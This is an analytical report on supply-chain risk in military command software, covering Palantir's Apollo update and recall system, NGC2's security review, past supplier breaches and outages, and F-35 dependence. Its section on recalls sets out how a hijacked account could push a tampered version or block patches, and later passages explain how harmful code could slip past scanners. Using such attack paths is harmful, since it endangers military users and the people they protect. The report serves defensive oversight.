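Under the default in Palantir's *Roll-off strategies*, an installation keeps running a recalled version until a newer sound version is available on the channel it follows. Apollo goes back to an older version only if the person who issues the recall allows it. That person can also keep every installation on its current version, or test the change in a few environments first. The usual constraints on updates still apply, although Palantir gives a recall priority over most other work and by default lets it ignore maintenance windows for changes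 that cause no downtime.

Even so, recall is a powerful repair tool. In December 2021, researchers disclosed a severe flaw in Log4j, a widely used logging component. Palantir reports that it fixed the flaw within hours by upgrading thousands of services in more than 200 environments, including classified networks. This is the company's own account, but the speed is plausible for a system that already tracks which version every installation is running. With a dozen separate suppliers, someone would first have had to find out which systems contained Log4j and then wait for each supplier's patch.

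Palantir's development teams can recall releases, and an attacker could exploit this power. If an attacker took over an account that could both recall releases and add versions to a channel, they could publish a tampered version and recall the sound ones. Apollo would then move installations to the tampered version, as the newest one not recalled, ahead of ordinary upgrades.

An attacker could also block security patches. Palantir's *Recall ranges* describes an open-ended recall, which covers every later version, including those not yet published. It is meant to stop developers from releasing a known bug again, but an attacker could use it to keep a patch off the whole fleet until someone noticed and edited the recall.

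Someone would probably notice a false recall of a major product, because many people would see it. Palantir's *Overview* of recalls shows that Apollo displays who issued each recall and why. The deception would be harder to spot if the attacker gave a believable reason and the tampered version worked normally for its first few weeks.

### Networks with no outside connection

Many military networks have no direct connection to the outside, so a hub on the internet cannot reach them. Each isolated network has its own hub. According to Palantir's *Export and Import*, the outside hub packs new versions and recall notices into a file called a bundle. Someone carries or transfers the bundle to the isolated network by an approved method and imports it. The inside hub then issues its own plans.

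The gap gives the customer some protection. An attacker who controls the outside hub cannot send commands directly into the network and has to put the attack in a bundle. According to Palantir's *Guidelines for exporting and importing data in Apollo*, a bundle cannot change the inside hub's settings or permissions, which stay under the control of administrators inside. If a bundle contains a workspace with special privileges, the inside hub imports the workspace without those privileges, and someone inside has to approve them again.

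The inside hub opens a change request for the configuration changes in a bundle and approves most requests automatically. According to Palantir's *Change requests on Environment import*, a person must approve a change only when it affects the environment's security, for example by altering network rules. A change to the order in which MSS ranks targets would presumably not need a person's approval.

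The reviewer also has to accept or reject all of an environment's changes together. If a second bundle arrives while the first is still waiting, Apollo adds its changes to the same request. A reviewer who delays to look more closely can therefore end up with more to review, and may have to either accept a suspicious change or hold up an urgent one.

Isolation also slows repair, because the inside hub receives a recall notice only when the next bundle arrives. Palantir lets customers shorten the wait by preparing small bundles that contain just the fix for an incident, but someone still has to move them onto the isolated network.

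The staff who transfer and approve updates may work for the supplier. Palantir wrote in 2023 that, for its cloud service on secret-level networks, its own network operations team transferred the updates and another Palantir team, Baseline, approved configuration changes. Apollo then installed the update without further intervention. By this account, one company wrote the software, moved it onto the isolated networks and approved its settings. MSS may have a different arrangement, but the Marine Corps message that called it "government-owned, contractor-operated" suggests that Palantir's staff at least help operate it.

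### What the customer can refuse or delay

In principle, customers have a good deal of control over updates. Palantir describes Apollo as a "pull" system, in which developers decide when a version is ready for a channel and the operators of each environment decide which channel to follow. Operators can choose a slow channel, set maintenance windows, cancel a plan or create a suppression window that blocks changes altogether. Administrators decide who must approve changes, although Palantir's *Required approvers* notes that Apollo comes with default policies.

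Some of Apollo's defaults favour the supplier. Many modern upgrades need no downtime, and for these Apollo by default follows the maintenance window that the product's developers set. The customer's own window applies only if someone changes that setting. A customer who has set a Sunday night window and left the default alone could see its software change on a Tuesday afternoon.

Palantir says that Apollo always applies a suppression window that a person created, even when it would otherwise reverse a failed upgrade. The window also appears to block recalls, since the exceptions cover only windows that Apollo created itself. Cancelling a change that has already started is less certain. According to Palantir's *Suppression windows and canceling Plans*, the cancellation could take a long time or never happen if the local agent has stopped responding.

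An operator can override all of these checks with an emergency command. Apollo will then install the version the operator specifies, even outside the maintenance window, during a suppression window or on a component that is already failing. Palantir's *Issuing commands* presents this as a tool for stability incidents, when waiting for the normal checks would prolong a failure. Apollo records who issued the command and any reason they gave, which helps investigators afterwards but does not stop the installation.

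The customer's control therefore depends on who holds the operator role. A suppression window stops the supplier only if military staff alone hold the role, because Palantir staff who held it could override the window with a command. In a 2023 description of its secret-level service, Palantir said its Baseline team held the roles for operating environments, restricted to a smaller group where security rules required it. It is unclear from the published manuals who holds these roles for MSS, and an oversight committee could usefully ask.

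A command that refused every update would keep out a tampered version, but it would also miss security patches and might lose compatibility with headquarters running newer software. Operators can realistically delay an update for days or weeks, but seldom for years.

### What an authority to operate covers

Before a system runs on a government network, an authorising official has to judge it secure enough and grant it an authority to operate. The Pentagon bases these decisions on the Risk Management Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US standards agency. The framework has a long list of controls, which are security requirements for the system and the organisation that runs it. One control requires the organisation to set rules for remote access and to authorise such access before anyone connects. The supplier shows how it meets the controls, and the official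 decides whether to accept the remaining risk.

In October 2022, the Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs much of the Pentagon's networks, gave Palantir's cloud service a provisional authorisation at Impact Level 6. Palantir describes this as the highest of four levels and the only one that covers classified data. Other government offices can reuse the result instead of doing a long audit of their own. One thorough assessment is probably better than ten hurried ones, but if the assessors miss a problem, every office that relies on their work will miss it too.

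Palantir met many of the controls by showing how Apollo works, including its scans, approvals and records of changes. The authorisation therefore covers the process for delivering updates more than the content of any one update. An assessor can confirm that somebody has to approve a configuration change, but a later change might still be harmful, and the person who approves it might not understand it.

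A conventional authorisation suits software that changes rarely, because a major change can require another review. Under a continuous authority to operate, which the Pentagon set out in 2022, officials approve the way a team builds, tests and monitors its software. New versions can then go live without separate approval, as long as the monitoring stays satisfactory. The Pentagon's 2025 Software Fast Track initiative is meant to shorten the first approval by relying more on outside assessments and on suppliers' lists of the components in their software.

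The case for these schemes is strong, because a military that takes a year to approve a patch leaves a known vulnerability in its network for that year. But the schemes also make the build and release process more valuable to an attacker. Once officials have approved that process, a tampered version that comes through it carries the same approval as a sound one.

### The Army's memo on the NGC2 prototype

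The clearest public record of a failed check concerns the Army's NGC2 prototype. On 5 September 2025, Gabriele Chiulli, the Army technology official responsible for authorising the prototype, signed an internal memo that rated it "very high risk". Reuters saw the memo, and BNN Bloomberg carried the Reuters report as *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system ‘very high risk’*.

Chiulli's most serious findings were that any authorised user could open every application and all the data, regardless of their clearance or whether they needed the information for their job, and that the system kept no log of what users did. A spy with an ordinary account could have read classified material, and investigators would have had no record of it.

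The memo also criticised the platform for hosting other companies' applications that had not been through the Army's security assessment. One had 25 high-severity vulnerabilities in its code, and three others each had more than 200 vulnerabilities that still needed assessment. The larger numbers may overstate the risk, because automated scanners often flag weaknesses that nobody could exploit in practice, but the applications were on the platform before the Army had checked whether these could be exploited. Chiulli concluded that the Army could not "verify that the software itself is secure" and that an adversary was likely to gain lasting access without detection.

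Chiulli wrote that "a rush to get capabilities into the system without actual oversight" was partly to blame, as quoted in Pomerleau's *Army says it’s mitigated ‘critical’ cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype*. Anduril had boasted that it had a prototype working in a battlefield test eight weeks after it won the contract.

The Army and the companies all played down the memo after it became public at the start of October. Anduril called the findings "an outdated snapshot" and said it had already dealt with them as part of normal development. *Army Discovers, Immediately Resolves NGC2 Cybersecurity Risks* (Collins, 2025) quoted Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer and Chiulli's supervisor, as saying that the review had helped the programme and the supplier sort through the vulnerabilities and "put mitigations in place". That headline overstated the progress, since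 Garciga told Reuters (2025) a day after it appeared that he thought one application still had vulnerabilities. He also said many of the problems had taken only days or weeks to fix.

Palantir replied that "no vulnerabilities were found in the Palantir platform". This may be true, but it does not answer the memo. NGC2 contained software from several companies, and its worst failings were in controlling who could see what and keeping records. A system can fail in these ways even if each company's product passes its own tests.

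The people who replied also had a stake in the programme, and they said more about fixing vulnerabilities than about access controls and logs. Engineers can often patch a code flaw in a day, but giving each user the right access across dozens of applications that share one data layer is much harder. In fairness to the Army, the prototype was about two months old, and its own official had found the problems and put them in writing, which is how a review should work. However, the applications were on the platform before the review, which is worrying.

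### Checks on NGC2 since the memo

By the summer of 2026, the Army had moved the checks earlier. Joe Welch, who is in charge of modernising the Army's command systems, told Axios that every application now goes through code scans, a risk assessment and a technical review before it enters the system (*How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future*). Security teams keep scanning the software while it is in use. Army Cyber Command also assessed the system's defences during the past year's tests and passed its findings to the developers.

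Army leaders also told Axios that cybersecurity had shaped the platform from the beginning and had kept out suppliers who could not meet the requirements. That account is hard to reconcile with Chiulli's memo, which described applications that had skipped the Army's assessment. The Army more likely tightened its rules after the memo, which would be a good outcome.

The best evidence of improvement is an incident during recent testing, when monitoring tools detected unusual behavior in one application and automatically cut it off. Investigators then looked into whether someone had compromised it. Lieutenant Colonel Ruben Rangel of the 4th Infantry Division described the incident to Axios, which did not report what the investigators found. Even a false alarm would show that the Army can now see some of what its software is doing and act on it quickly, which Chiulli said it could not do in September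 2025. It would be weaker evidence that the Army can detect a person misusing a valid account.

Code scanners look for known flaws and for patterns that often cause them. They are much worse at detecting harmful code that a supplier, or someone inside it, wrote to look normal. For example, a few lines that lower the priority of one type of target on one date could contain no vulnerability for a scanner to find.

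The reviewers also have a lot to examine. Soldiers tried more than 90 technologies at the July 2026 exercise, according to DefenseScoop (2026), and more than 60 companies contribute to NGC2. Major General Patrick Ellis, who commands the 4th Infantry Division, argued that waiting to run security scans until the system was complete "would take forever". He is right that continuous scanning is the only practical method for software that keeps changing, but it leaves reviewers without a fixed version to examine at length.

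The pace of updates will increase. The exercise ended the prototype stage, and the Army now plans "rapid and continuous delivery" to its units, starting with I Corps headquarters later in 2026, according to the U.S. Army's *Army leaders* (2026). Army Secretary Dan Driscoll said at the time that the biggest risk to national security was "not moving fast enough". An authorising official who wanted to hold back a release would have to argue against that view.

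Anduril's Lattice, which provides the layer beneath these applications, is harder to update on devices near the front. At the exercise, some soldiers temporarily lost access to parts of NGC2 because of poor connections. A vehicle that loses its connection cannot receive a correction until it reconnects, so in a long fight units could be running several versions at once. The units under the heaviest jamming would get patches last, though the delay would also protect them for a while from a tampered update.

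An application is also much easier to quarantine than the common data layer beneath it. The Army can cut off one tool out of forty and keep fighting with the rest. If it distrusted an update to the data layer, cutting off that layer would disconnect all forty tools, so commanders would need a safe earlier version to return to or another way to pass orders.

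## What happened when a widely shared supplier was breached or failed?

There appears to be no publicly confirmed case since 2025 of an attacker compromising Palantir's or Anduril's command software. The best evidence of what such an attack might do comes from four commercial suppliers whose customers all relied on the same product or service. Attackers broke into SolarWinds and Viasat, while CrowdStrike and Starlink caused their own failures.

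| Case | What customers shared | Reach | How long it lasted | How it came to light | How it was undone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SolarWinds, 2020 | Network-management software | Nearly 18,000 customers could have received the altered update; attackers exploited fewer than 100 | About eight months from the first altered update to discovery | A cybersecurity firm found evidence of it | Agencies disconnected the software, rebuilt systems and reset accounts |
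| Viasat, February 2022 | Satellite broadband | Several thousand customers in Ukraine, tens of thousands elsewhere in Europe | Modems failed within hours; replacement took weeks | Operators saw modems drop off the network | Remote updates and nearly 30,000 new modems |
| CrowdStrike, July 2024 | Security software | About 8.5 million Windows devices | 78 minutes to withdraw the fault; about ten days to near-full recovery | Computers crashed | The company withdrew the file and customers repaired their machines |
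| Starlink, July 2025 | Satellite internet | A network with more than 6 million users | About two and a half hours | Users lost their connections | SpaceX restored its core software |

### The SolarWinds update of 2020

SolarWinds, a Texas company, sells Orion, a program that organisations use to monitor and manage their computer networks. Russia's foreign intelligence service broke into the company as early as January 2019, according to *Federal Response to SolarWinds and Microsoft Exchange Incidents* (2022), an inquiry by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. A year later, the Russian service began using Orion's updates to reach SolarWinds' customers.

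SolarWinds' *An Investigative Update of the Cyberattack* explains that the attackers tampered with the automated system that turns Orion's source code into an installable program, so that it added malicious code. They left the source code itself unchanged, so an engineer who reviewed it would have found nothing wrong. The attackers did a test run in October 2019, and customers could download the altered updates from late March to early June 2020.

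After a customer installed one of these updates, the malicious file stayed dormant for about two weeks, long enough to outlast a two-week staged roll-out. It then gathered information about the customer's systems and tried to contact a server that the attackers controlled. The attackers then decided whether to go further.

Nearly 18,000 customers could have received an altered update, but SolarWinds estimates that the attackers hacked fewer than 100 of them. Some customers never installed the update, and others ran it on servers without internet access, where the malicious code could not contact the attackers. SolarWinds has an interest in a low number, though it says that US government estimates are consistent with its own.

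An armed force would face a higher risk than the low percentage suggests. The attackers picked customers with high intelligence value, including nine federal agencies, and a military headquarters would be among the most valuable targets. GAO notes that they used their access mainly for spying but could have carried out "far more destructive operations".

A cybersecurity firm found the first evidence in November 2020. On 13 December, the US government's civilian cybersecurity agency ordered federal agencies to disconnect or power down the affected software. Removing the update did not necessarily remove the intruders, because they had also installed other malware and used genuine login credentials. More than a year later, GAO warned that the intruders might still have undiscovered access to some networks. Similarly, replacing a tampered version through a supplier's recall cannot remove an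 intruder who has already moved elsewhere.

Agencies also struggled to collect evidence because they had kept different amounts of data on network activity. Investigators would have had even less evidence from the 2025 NGC2 prototype, which did not log what users did.

SolarWinds now builds its software in three separate environments, each with its own login credentials, and compares the results. An attacker would have to make the same change in all three to escape notice. This is a good defence against the method used in 2020, but it wouldn't catch harmful code already in the source, because all three would build the same harmful program.

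### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

CrowdStrike's Falcon software watches computers for signs of intrusion, and the company regularly sends it new detection rules. CrowdStrike sent a faulty set of rules to Windows computers at 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024 and withdrew it at 05:27, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). The failure was not caused by an attack.

In those 78 minutes, the rules reached about 8.5 million devices. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike* reports that Microsoft put this at less than 1 per cent of all Windows devices. The crashes still caused major disruption at hospitals and airlines.

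CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) attributes the crash to a small mismatch. The rules called for 21 pieces of data, but the software supplied only 20. This caused no trouble for months because the tests and the earlier rules accepted any value in the 21st position, so the software never read it. The new rules required a specific value there, and when the software tried to read it, it went past the end of its data and crashed Windows. The company's automatic checker had approved the rules because it was also written on the assumption that there would be 21 pieces of data.

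CrowdStrike already released new versions of its Falcon program in stages, first to its own computers and then to early adopters, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. But the company treated detection rules as data and sent them out without those stages, so customers running an older version of the program could still receive the faulty rules.

Palantir's module updates had a similar gap until May 2026. In a command platform such as the Maven Smart System, a new list of target priorities might count as data, yet it could change the system's recommendations as much as new code would, and a military that stages only code updates would miss that change.

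Withdrawing the rules protected computers that had not yet received them. Many of the others kept restarting and could not reliably download a correction, so staff often had to repair them by hand. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) reports that by 24 July the number of its Windows installations online was more than 97 per cent of the number the week before, and that by 29 July it was about 99 per cent. These percentages include computers that never crashed, so they overstate how quickly the damaged ones recovered. An army would find repair by hand much harder if the computers were in vehicles spread along a front.

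Still, CrowdStrike stopped the fault from spreading to more computers within little more than an hour, without asking each customer to act. A dozen smaller suppliers would probably not have made the same mistake on the same day, but they would have been slower to fix a component they all shared, as happened with Log4j. CrowdStrike has since begun releasing its detection rules in stages and letting customers decide when and where to install them.

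### The attack on Viasat's satellite network

Viasat, an American company, owns KA-SAT, a satellite that provides broadband in Europe. On 24 February 2022, the day Russia invaded Ukraine, attackers disabled tens of thousands of modems on the satellite's network.

The attackers got in through a misconfigured remote-access device, according to Viasat's *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* (2022). They then reached the part of the network that staff used to manage modems and sent commands to many of them at once. Because the commands were of a legitimate kind, the modems carried them out and overwrote data they needed to connect. Viasat said it had no evidence that the attackers had used its normal process for distributing modem software, although later accounts describe them sending a data-wiping program through an update server.

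Staged updates offer little protection against someone who can issue commands directly. Apollo has emergency commands, so an attacker might find an operator's account more useful than a tampered update.

At 03:02 UTC, Viasat's staff saw modems in Ukraine begin flooding the network with traffic, which made it hard for other modems to stay connected. They then saw large numbers of modems across Europe go offline over about 45 minutes, starting at about 04:15. The attack disabled most of the active modems in Ukraine on the affected part of the network. It also cut the remote link to 5,800 wind turbines in Germany, whose operators were not involved in the war.

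Viasat largely stabilised the network within hours, but repairing the modems took much longer. Some received a fix over the satellite link. A factory reset could restore the rest, but Viasat judged it quicker to send new ones, and by 30 March it had shipped nearly 30,000 to its distributors.

Viasat says the attack hit a consumer service and spared the government users it managed directly. But the disabled modems in Ukraine included some that military and other government agencies used, according to *Viasat KA-SAT attack (2022)*, a case summary from CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre in Estonia. Both accounts can be true if Ukrainian units had bought an ordinary subscription through a distributor. The American and British governments concluded that the attackers meant to disrupt Ukrainian military command.

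The attackers disabled modems in one partition of the KA-SAT network, and the separation between customers kept service running for users elsewhere. Another company, Skylogic, ran the affected partition for Viasat under a temporary agreement after a takeover, so a customer who had checked only Viasat's own security would have missed the weak point. An army that buys command software should likewise find out which other companies can send commands to its systems.

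### The Starlink outage of July 2025

Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, became essential to Ukraine's forces because it resisted Russian jamming. By April 2025, Ukraine had received more than 50,000 terminals. On the evening of 24 July, Robert Brovdi, who commands Ukraine's drone forces, wrote that Starlink was "down across the entire front". Service returned about two and a half hours later, according to a Reuters report carried by Arab News, *Ukraine says Starlink's global outage hit its military communications* (2025).

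During the outage, Ukrainian crews flew combat missions without a video feed and used strike drones for reconnaissance. One drone commander told Reuters that his unit had postponed several operations. These accounts show that the outage disrupted the fighting, but not whether it changed the result anywhere.

SpaceX blamed the outage on a failure of the internal software that runs its core network. It later told resellers that the trouble had started during an upgrade to its computers on the ground, according to ISPreview (2025), a British site that covers internet providers. *Starlink Outage Analysis*, by the network-monitoring company ThousandEyes, explains that those computers host the software that controls how traffic moves through the constellation. Starlink's thousands of satellites gave it little protection because they all relied on that software. Similarly, buying more drones or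 launchers would do little to protect an army from a fault in the data layer that connects them.

In August, another Starlink outage left two dozen of the US Navy's unmanned boats adrift off California for almost an hour during a test (Jeans, 2026, *Exclusive-Starlink outage hit drone tests, exposing Pentagon’s growing reliance on SpaceX*). An outage on 15 September again disrupted service at the front in Ukraine, according to Notebookcheck's *Starlink global outage happens again with satellite Internet service down*.

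Oleksandr Dmitriev, who founded a Ukrainian system that combines video from thousands of drone crews, said commanding units through cloud services is a "huge risk". He wants local systems that work without the internet. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, said Starlink's benefits outweigh the risk of an outage.

Clark is probably right that an army with Starlink is better off than one without it, but that doesn't justify going without a backup. A software fault has the same immediate effect on a crew at the front as a deliberate cut in service, such as the one Reuters reports Elon Musk ordered in 2022.

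### Reported breaches of military systems since 2025

In February 2026, the internet entrepreneur Kim Dotcom claimed that hackers had used AI to gain full control of Palantir's systems. *Ким Дотком* (2026), a report by the Bulgarian broadcaster Eurocom, notes that no independent source had confirmed the claim and that Palantir had not confirmed a breach. Dotcom also claimed that the company was developing nuclear and biological weapons for Ukraine, which makes him an unreliable source on the alleged breach.

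Palantir hired hackers to test its network, and they broke in (Fortune, 2016). Fortune noted that such testers nearly always get in, so the result is weak evidence of how Palantir's security compares with that of other companies. The test is also a decade old and doesn't show that the hackers could have altered software on its way to customers.

The lack of a confirmed breach is only mildly reassuring. The SolarWinds attackers went undiscovered for months, and a government that found a similar breach in its command software might classify it. The public record is less reliable for the dozens of smaller companies that contribute to NGC2, because a breach at one of them could attract little attention.

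The closest recent case is Cloud One, the US Air Force's main cloud-computing platform. By November 2026, hackers had reportedly broken into it, putting a large amount of tactical, personnel and logistics data at risk (Stone and Satter, 2026, *Hackers breach US Air Force flagship Cloud One computing platform*). An Associated Press report published by SecurityWeek, *Hackers Got Into the Air Force Cloud Computing System* (2026), says the breach did not affect any classified or mission-critical systems. Both accounts can be true, because unclassified data about personnel and supplies can still help an enemy.

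The breach of Cloud One, a US Air Force computing platform, shows that intruders can get into a system that many military programmes share. Cloud One is not command software from Palantir or Anduril, though, and the published reports do not establish that the hackers came in through a supplier. iTnews' *Hackers breach US Air Force's flagship computing platform* (2026) reports that the intrusion came to light during upgrade work. If so, the discovery may have been partly luck.

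The breach came as the Pentagon approached a 2027 deadline for "zero trust", in which a network keeps checking users and devices instead of trusting anyone already inside. Experts told Bernstein (2026), in *US Air Force cloud breach underscores risks*, that organisations have to keep working towards zero trust because it is a moving target. Zero trust would make it harder for an intruder to move around a network, but it would be less useful against a tampered update that administrators had approved.

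### How a military network would differ

SolarWinds' customers, CrowdStrike's customers and Viasat's modems all accepted something harmful because it came through a channel they trusted. Starlink's users, by contrast, lost service when the supplier's own computers failed. Isolated military networks have some protection against both kinds of failure, but that protection depends on the attacker's goal.

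Isolating a server from the internet works best against spying. The malicious code in Orion needed to contact its makers, which it could not do without internet access. Sabotage may need no such contact, because harmful code delivered in an update could act on its own.

Isolating a network would also protect it from many accidental faults. CrowdStrike withdrew its faulty rules after 78 minutes, and an isolated network that received updates once a week would probably never have installed them. Locally run software has an advantage over Starlink, because a headquarters with its own copy of MSS could keep working when the supplier's central systems failed.

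Local approval would make an attack like the one on Viasat harder, provided that someone independent of the supplier gives it.

A military supplier also has far fewer installations to repair than CrowdStrike did, so a small team could check each of the most important ones. But losing one command platform could halt a whole headquarters' work, whereas most of the computers that crashed in 2024 served one person or one task.

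Fewer installations also mean fewer people who might notice an attack. FireEye, the cybersecurity firm that exposed the SolarWinds campaign, was a SolarWinds customer investigating a breach of its own network. Palantir's commercial customers might similarly notice tampering in the code they share with MSS. They could not notice a change to the parts that only the military uses, so the Pentagon would have to find it without them.

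## Is one compromised software supplier more dangerous than a compromised hardware supplier?

A compromised supplier of command software could harm more of an armed force, and sooner, than a compromised maker of weapons or parts. But its customers could usually repair the damage faster, because they can replace a program without taking an aircraft apart. "Compromised" here means that someone hostile, such as a foreign intelligence service or a disloyal employee, controls part of what the supplier delivers.

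Software and hardware suppliers are hard to separate because modern weapons also run on their makers' software. For example, one company builds the F-35 fighter, and the many countries that fly it all need that company's help to keep it useful.

### The F-35 and its single supplier

Lockheed Martin is the prime contractor for the F-35. US forces operate more than 800 of the jets and plan to buy about 1,700 more, according to GAO's *F-35 Sustainment* (2026). The jets' owners still depend on Lockheed and the US government for logistics software, data about enemy defences and spare parts.

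TWZ's *You Don’t Need A Kill Switch To Hobble Exported F-35s* describes how air forces manage the jet's parts and plan its missions through a network called ALIS, which the programme has been replacing with ODIN. Before a flight, crews use the network to load mission data files, which contain models of enemy radars and other threats. The jet uses these files to identify what its sensors detect and to find the route on which an enemy is least likely to see it. If a file left out a radar, the pilot might fly straight towards it.

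A US Air Force unit programs and tests these files for eleven countries. The countries pay the full cost, but US policy bars them from testing independently outside the continental United States. Britain asked for its own reprogramming laboratory, and the United States finally refused in 2009, according to Bill Sweetman, an aviation writer quoted by TWZ.

The US services and their foreign partners also draw F-35 spare parts from one global pool, GAO reported in 2019. Lockheed and Pratt & Whitney, which makes the engine, hold the rights to much of the technical data others would need for repairs. US military mechanics also lack data they need to repair some corrosion, so they rely on contractors for that work.

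Late software can ground sound aircraft even without an attack. In fiscal year 2025, American F-35s could fly at least one of their missions only 44 per cent of the time, down from 67 per cent in 2021. Air Force officials told GAO that part of the latest fall came from new jets that were unfit for missions because their software was late.

### The "kill switch" fears of 2025

After President Donald Trump paused military aid to Ukraine in March 2025, newspapers across Europe asked whether Washington could also switch off its allies' F-35s. Fortune (2025) described fears of a "kill switch" hidden in the jet's millions of lines of code. Lockheed Martin's *There Is No Kill Switch*, an article on the company's website, traces the idea to an unsubstantiated rumour on social media.

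The denials varied in strength. Belgium's chief of defence said only that his country had "no indication that this is possible". The Swiss defence department said that nobody could block the aircraft from outside. The Pentagon office that runs the programme said "There is no kill switch", as reported in Breaking Defense's *No, there’s no ‘kill switch’* (2025).

The programme office and two governments that had chosen the jet made these statements, so all three had reasons to reassure the public. Still, nobody has produced evidence of a switch. Outsiders can't check for one, because only governments can buy an F-35. Thubron reports in *Dutch defense chief claims F-35 could be "jailbroken like an iPhone"* that Ken Munro of the security company Pen Test Partners gave this restriction as a reason the jet's flaws are unlikely to become public.

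Even without a kill switch, the United States could make other countries' F-35s much less useful. Stacie Pettyjohn of the Center for a New American Security, an American think tank, told Breaking Defense that the jets could fly without software updates but "would be much more likely to be shot down". She said their owners would struggle to keep them flying for long without American parts and maintainers.

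That seems right, although nobody has tried it on a fleet in service. The nearest case is Turkey, which the United States expelled from the F-35 programme in 2019 for buying Russian air-defence missiles. Washington stopped the delivery of jets that Turkey had already paid for. This shows that a cut-off can happen, but not how quickly a working fleet would decline.

Israel is the only customer that has negotiated its way out of most of this dependence. It can fly its F-35s without ALIS or ODIN, install its own software and do major maintenance at home, though it still gets parts from abroad. Gijs Tuinman, the Dutch state secretary for defence, suggested a cruder alternative in February 2026, saying that one could "jailbreak an F-35 just like an iPhone". There is no sign that anyone has tried, according to Business Standard's *Dutch official's 'jailbreak' remark on US F-35 fighter jet sparks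 fears*. A country that jailbroke its F-35s would probably stop receiving upgrades.

The same dependence would help an attacker. TWZ has warned that someone who got into ALIS or ODIN could feed false information into the network or disrupt flying. Several countries have built firewalls to protect their data in it. A hostile service that wanted to weaken many F-35s at once would therefore do better to attack the software and data than the factory.

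Justin Bronk, an airpower specialist at the British think tank RUSI, accepted that dependence on the F-35 is real, but argued that countries that also rely on the United States for targeting, long-range communications and munitions have a bigger problem than the jet's data files. His point applies to command software as well, because even an air force with perfect aircraft needs to be told where the targets are.

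### How secure older weapons were

Weapons were already vulnerable before armed forces began to connect them through shared command platforms. GAO's *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018) reviewed tests from 2012 to 2017 and found that nearly all the major weapons under development had flaws that an enemy could use to stop them from carrying out their missions.

The testers needed little skill to break in. One two-person team gained access to a weapon system in an hour and full control in a day. Another guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds. A third made a message appear on the operators' screens telling them to insert two quarters to continue. Testers largely avoided detection.

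Repairs were slow even when officials knew about the flaws. In one programme, the developers had fixed only one of 20 flaws found in an earlier test, and the testers used the same vulnerabilities to take control again. Officials from another programme were supposed to install patches within 21 days, but fully testing a patch could take months. Some deployed weapons could receive patches only when they returned to particular locations.

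GAO warned that its examples didn't apply to every weapon, and that developers might fix a flaw before a system reached the troops. But the testers mostly used simple tools and worked for limited periods. A foreign intelligence service could spend years on the same target, so the tests may well have understated the danger.

The Pentagon has improved its testing since then, but its contracts have been slower to change. GAO's *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2021) examined five programmes and found that three had signed contracts with no cybersecurity requirements. A contractor has to deliver only what the contract specifies. The Army issued guidance on the problem in 2022. In May 2026, the Navy told GAO that it expected to finish its own guidance, which would also cover the Marine Corps, by the end of fiscal year 2028, more than seven years after GAO asked for it.

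Staff cuts since May 2025 "constrain the depth and breadth of oversight" that the Pentagon's independent operational test office can provide, according to a GAO report that Breaking Defense covered in *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). GAO saw a greater chance that weapons would reach troops with "undocumented shortfalls", including in their ability to survive attack. Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* notes that GAO identified a risk but did not confirm a case in which this had happened.

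The test office, DOT&E, also lacked data on software. For fiscal year 2025, it reported having too little data to judge whether US Cyber Command's connected systems could keep working under cyber attack. If the Pentagon can't yet judge this for the command that specialises in cyber operations, it may struggle to do so for a platform with more than 100,000 users.

The older arrangement, with many weapons from several suppliers, was also insecure. Its main protection was that an attacker who broke into one weapon did not automatically control the others. GAO noted in 2018 that this protection was weakening because weapons relied on outside command and navigation systems, and an attack on one of those systems could ruin a mission or cost lives.

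### Counterfeit and altered components

An attacker can also compromise a weapon through its parts. A counterfeit part is a copy or a used item sold as new and genuine, usually for profit, and it may fail early. An altered part has been sabotaged deliberately. For example, someone might change a chip in a jet's radar-warning receiver so that it ignores one frequency. Every aircraft with the altered chip would have the same blind spot, and engineers might not be able to fix it with software.

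Altered hardware spreads at the pace of production and repair. The American F-35 fleet grew from about 450 jets in fiscal year 2021 to just over 800 in 2025. An altered part installed only in new aircraft over those four years would have reached about 350 jets, or 44 per cent of the 2025 fleet. Repairs would have put it in some of the older jets as well.

Good records would help investigators find a compromised part, but the F-35's records are poor. GAO's *F-35 Program* found that about a million spare parts, worth $85 million, had gone missing, and that the Pentagon had reviewed the circumstances of only 2 per cent of the losses since 2018. The parts were worth $85 each on average, so most were presumably small items. The larger problem is that the Pentagon has lacked records of how many parts it bought and where they all are. *Pentagon can't track millions of F-35 spare parts, watchdog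 finds* (Peck, 2026) shows that auditors were still reporting this problem in November 2026.

Two months earlier, the Pentagon was investigating how a shipment of F-35 parts had gone astray, and Bloomberg reported that China had the parts, according to CBS News' *Pentagon probing how shipment of F-35 fighter jet parts was diverted*. The missing parts and the lost shipment show that parts can leave the Pentagon's control. If the Pentagon doesn't know where a part has been, it can't easily rule out tampering, though neither case is evidence that anyone altered a component.

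Replacing an altered part could take years, because a force would have to order the new one from suppliers that are already behind. A 2025 Lockheed study found that suppliers could not make enough of 48 F-35 parts to meet demand, and the 123 engines Pratt & Whitney delivered in 2024 were all late. The Vanguard USA's *GAO Flags Space Force Satellite Supply Chain Risks* reports that shortages of components such as circuit boards helped delay the first launch of a group of missile-warning satellites from September 2026 to May 2027.

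However, a hardware fault can affect fewer systems, because aircraft of the same type can contain parts of different ages and designs. Losey (2022), in *Pentagon grounds some F-35s after ejection on Texas runway*, reports that in December 2022 the Pentagon grounded some F-35s and left the rest flying after a crash in Texas that a suspect fuel tube may have caused.

### The two suppliers on five measures

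The table compares three attacks: an altered part, tampering with the F-35's shared data, and a tampered update to a command platform. The entries are judgements based on the known cases, since there is no public example of most of these attacks succeeding against a Western force.

| Measure | Altered part | F-35 logistics network and mission data | Command platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems it reaches | Weapons that contain the part | Much of the F-35 fleet, across many countries | Many headquarters, and the weapons that take targets from them |
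| Speed | Years | As fast as crews load new data | Minutes to weeks, depending on how the supplier stages updates |
| What it can change | The function of that part | What the jet recognises, its planned route and its supply of parts | What commanders see, which targets rank first and who receives orders |
| Chance of notice | Low if failures look like wear | Low for owners that can't test the data themselves | High for a crash, low for a small change |
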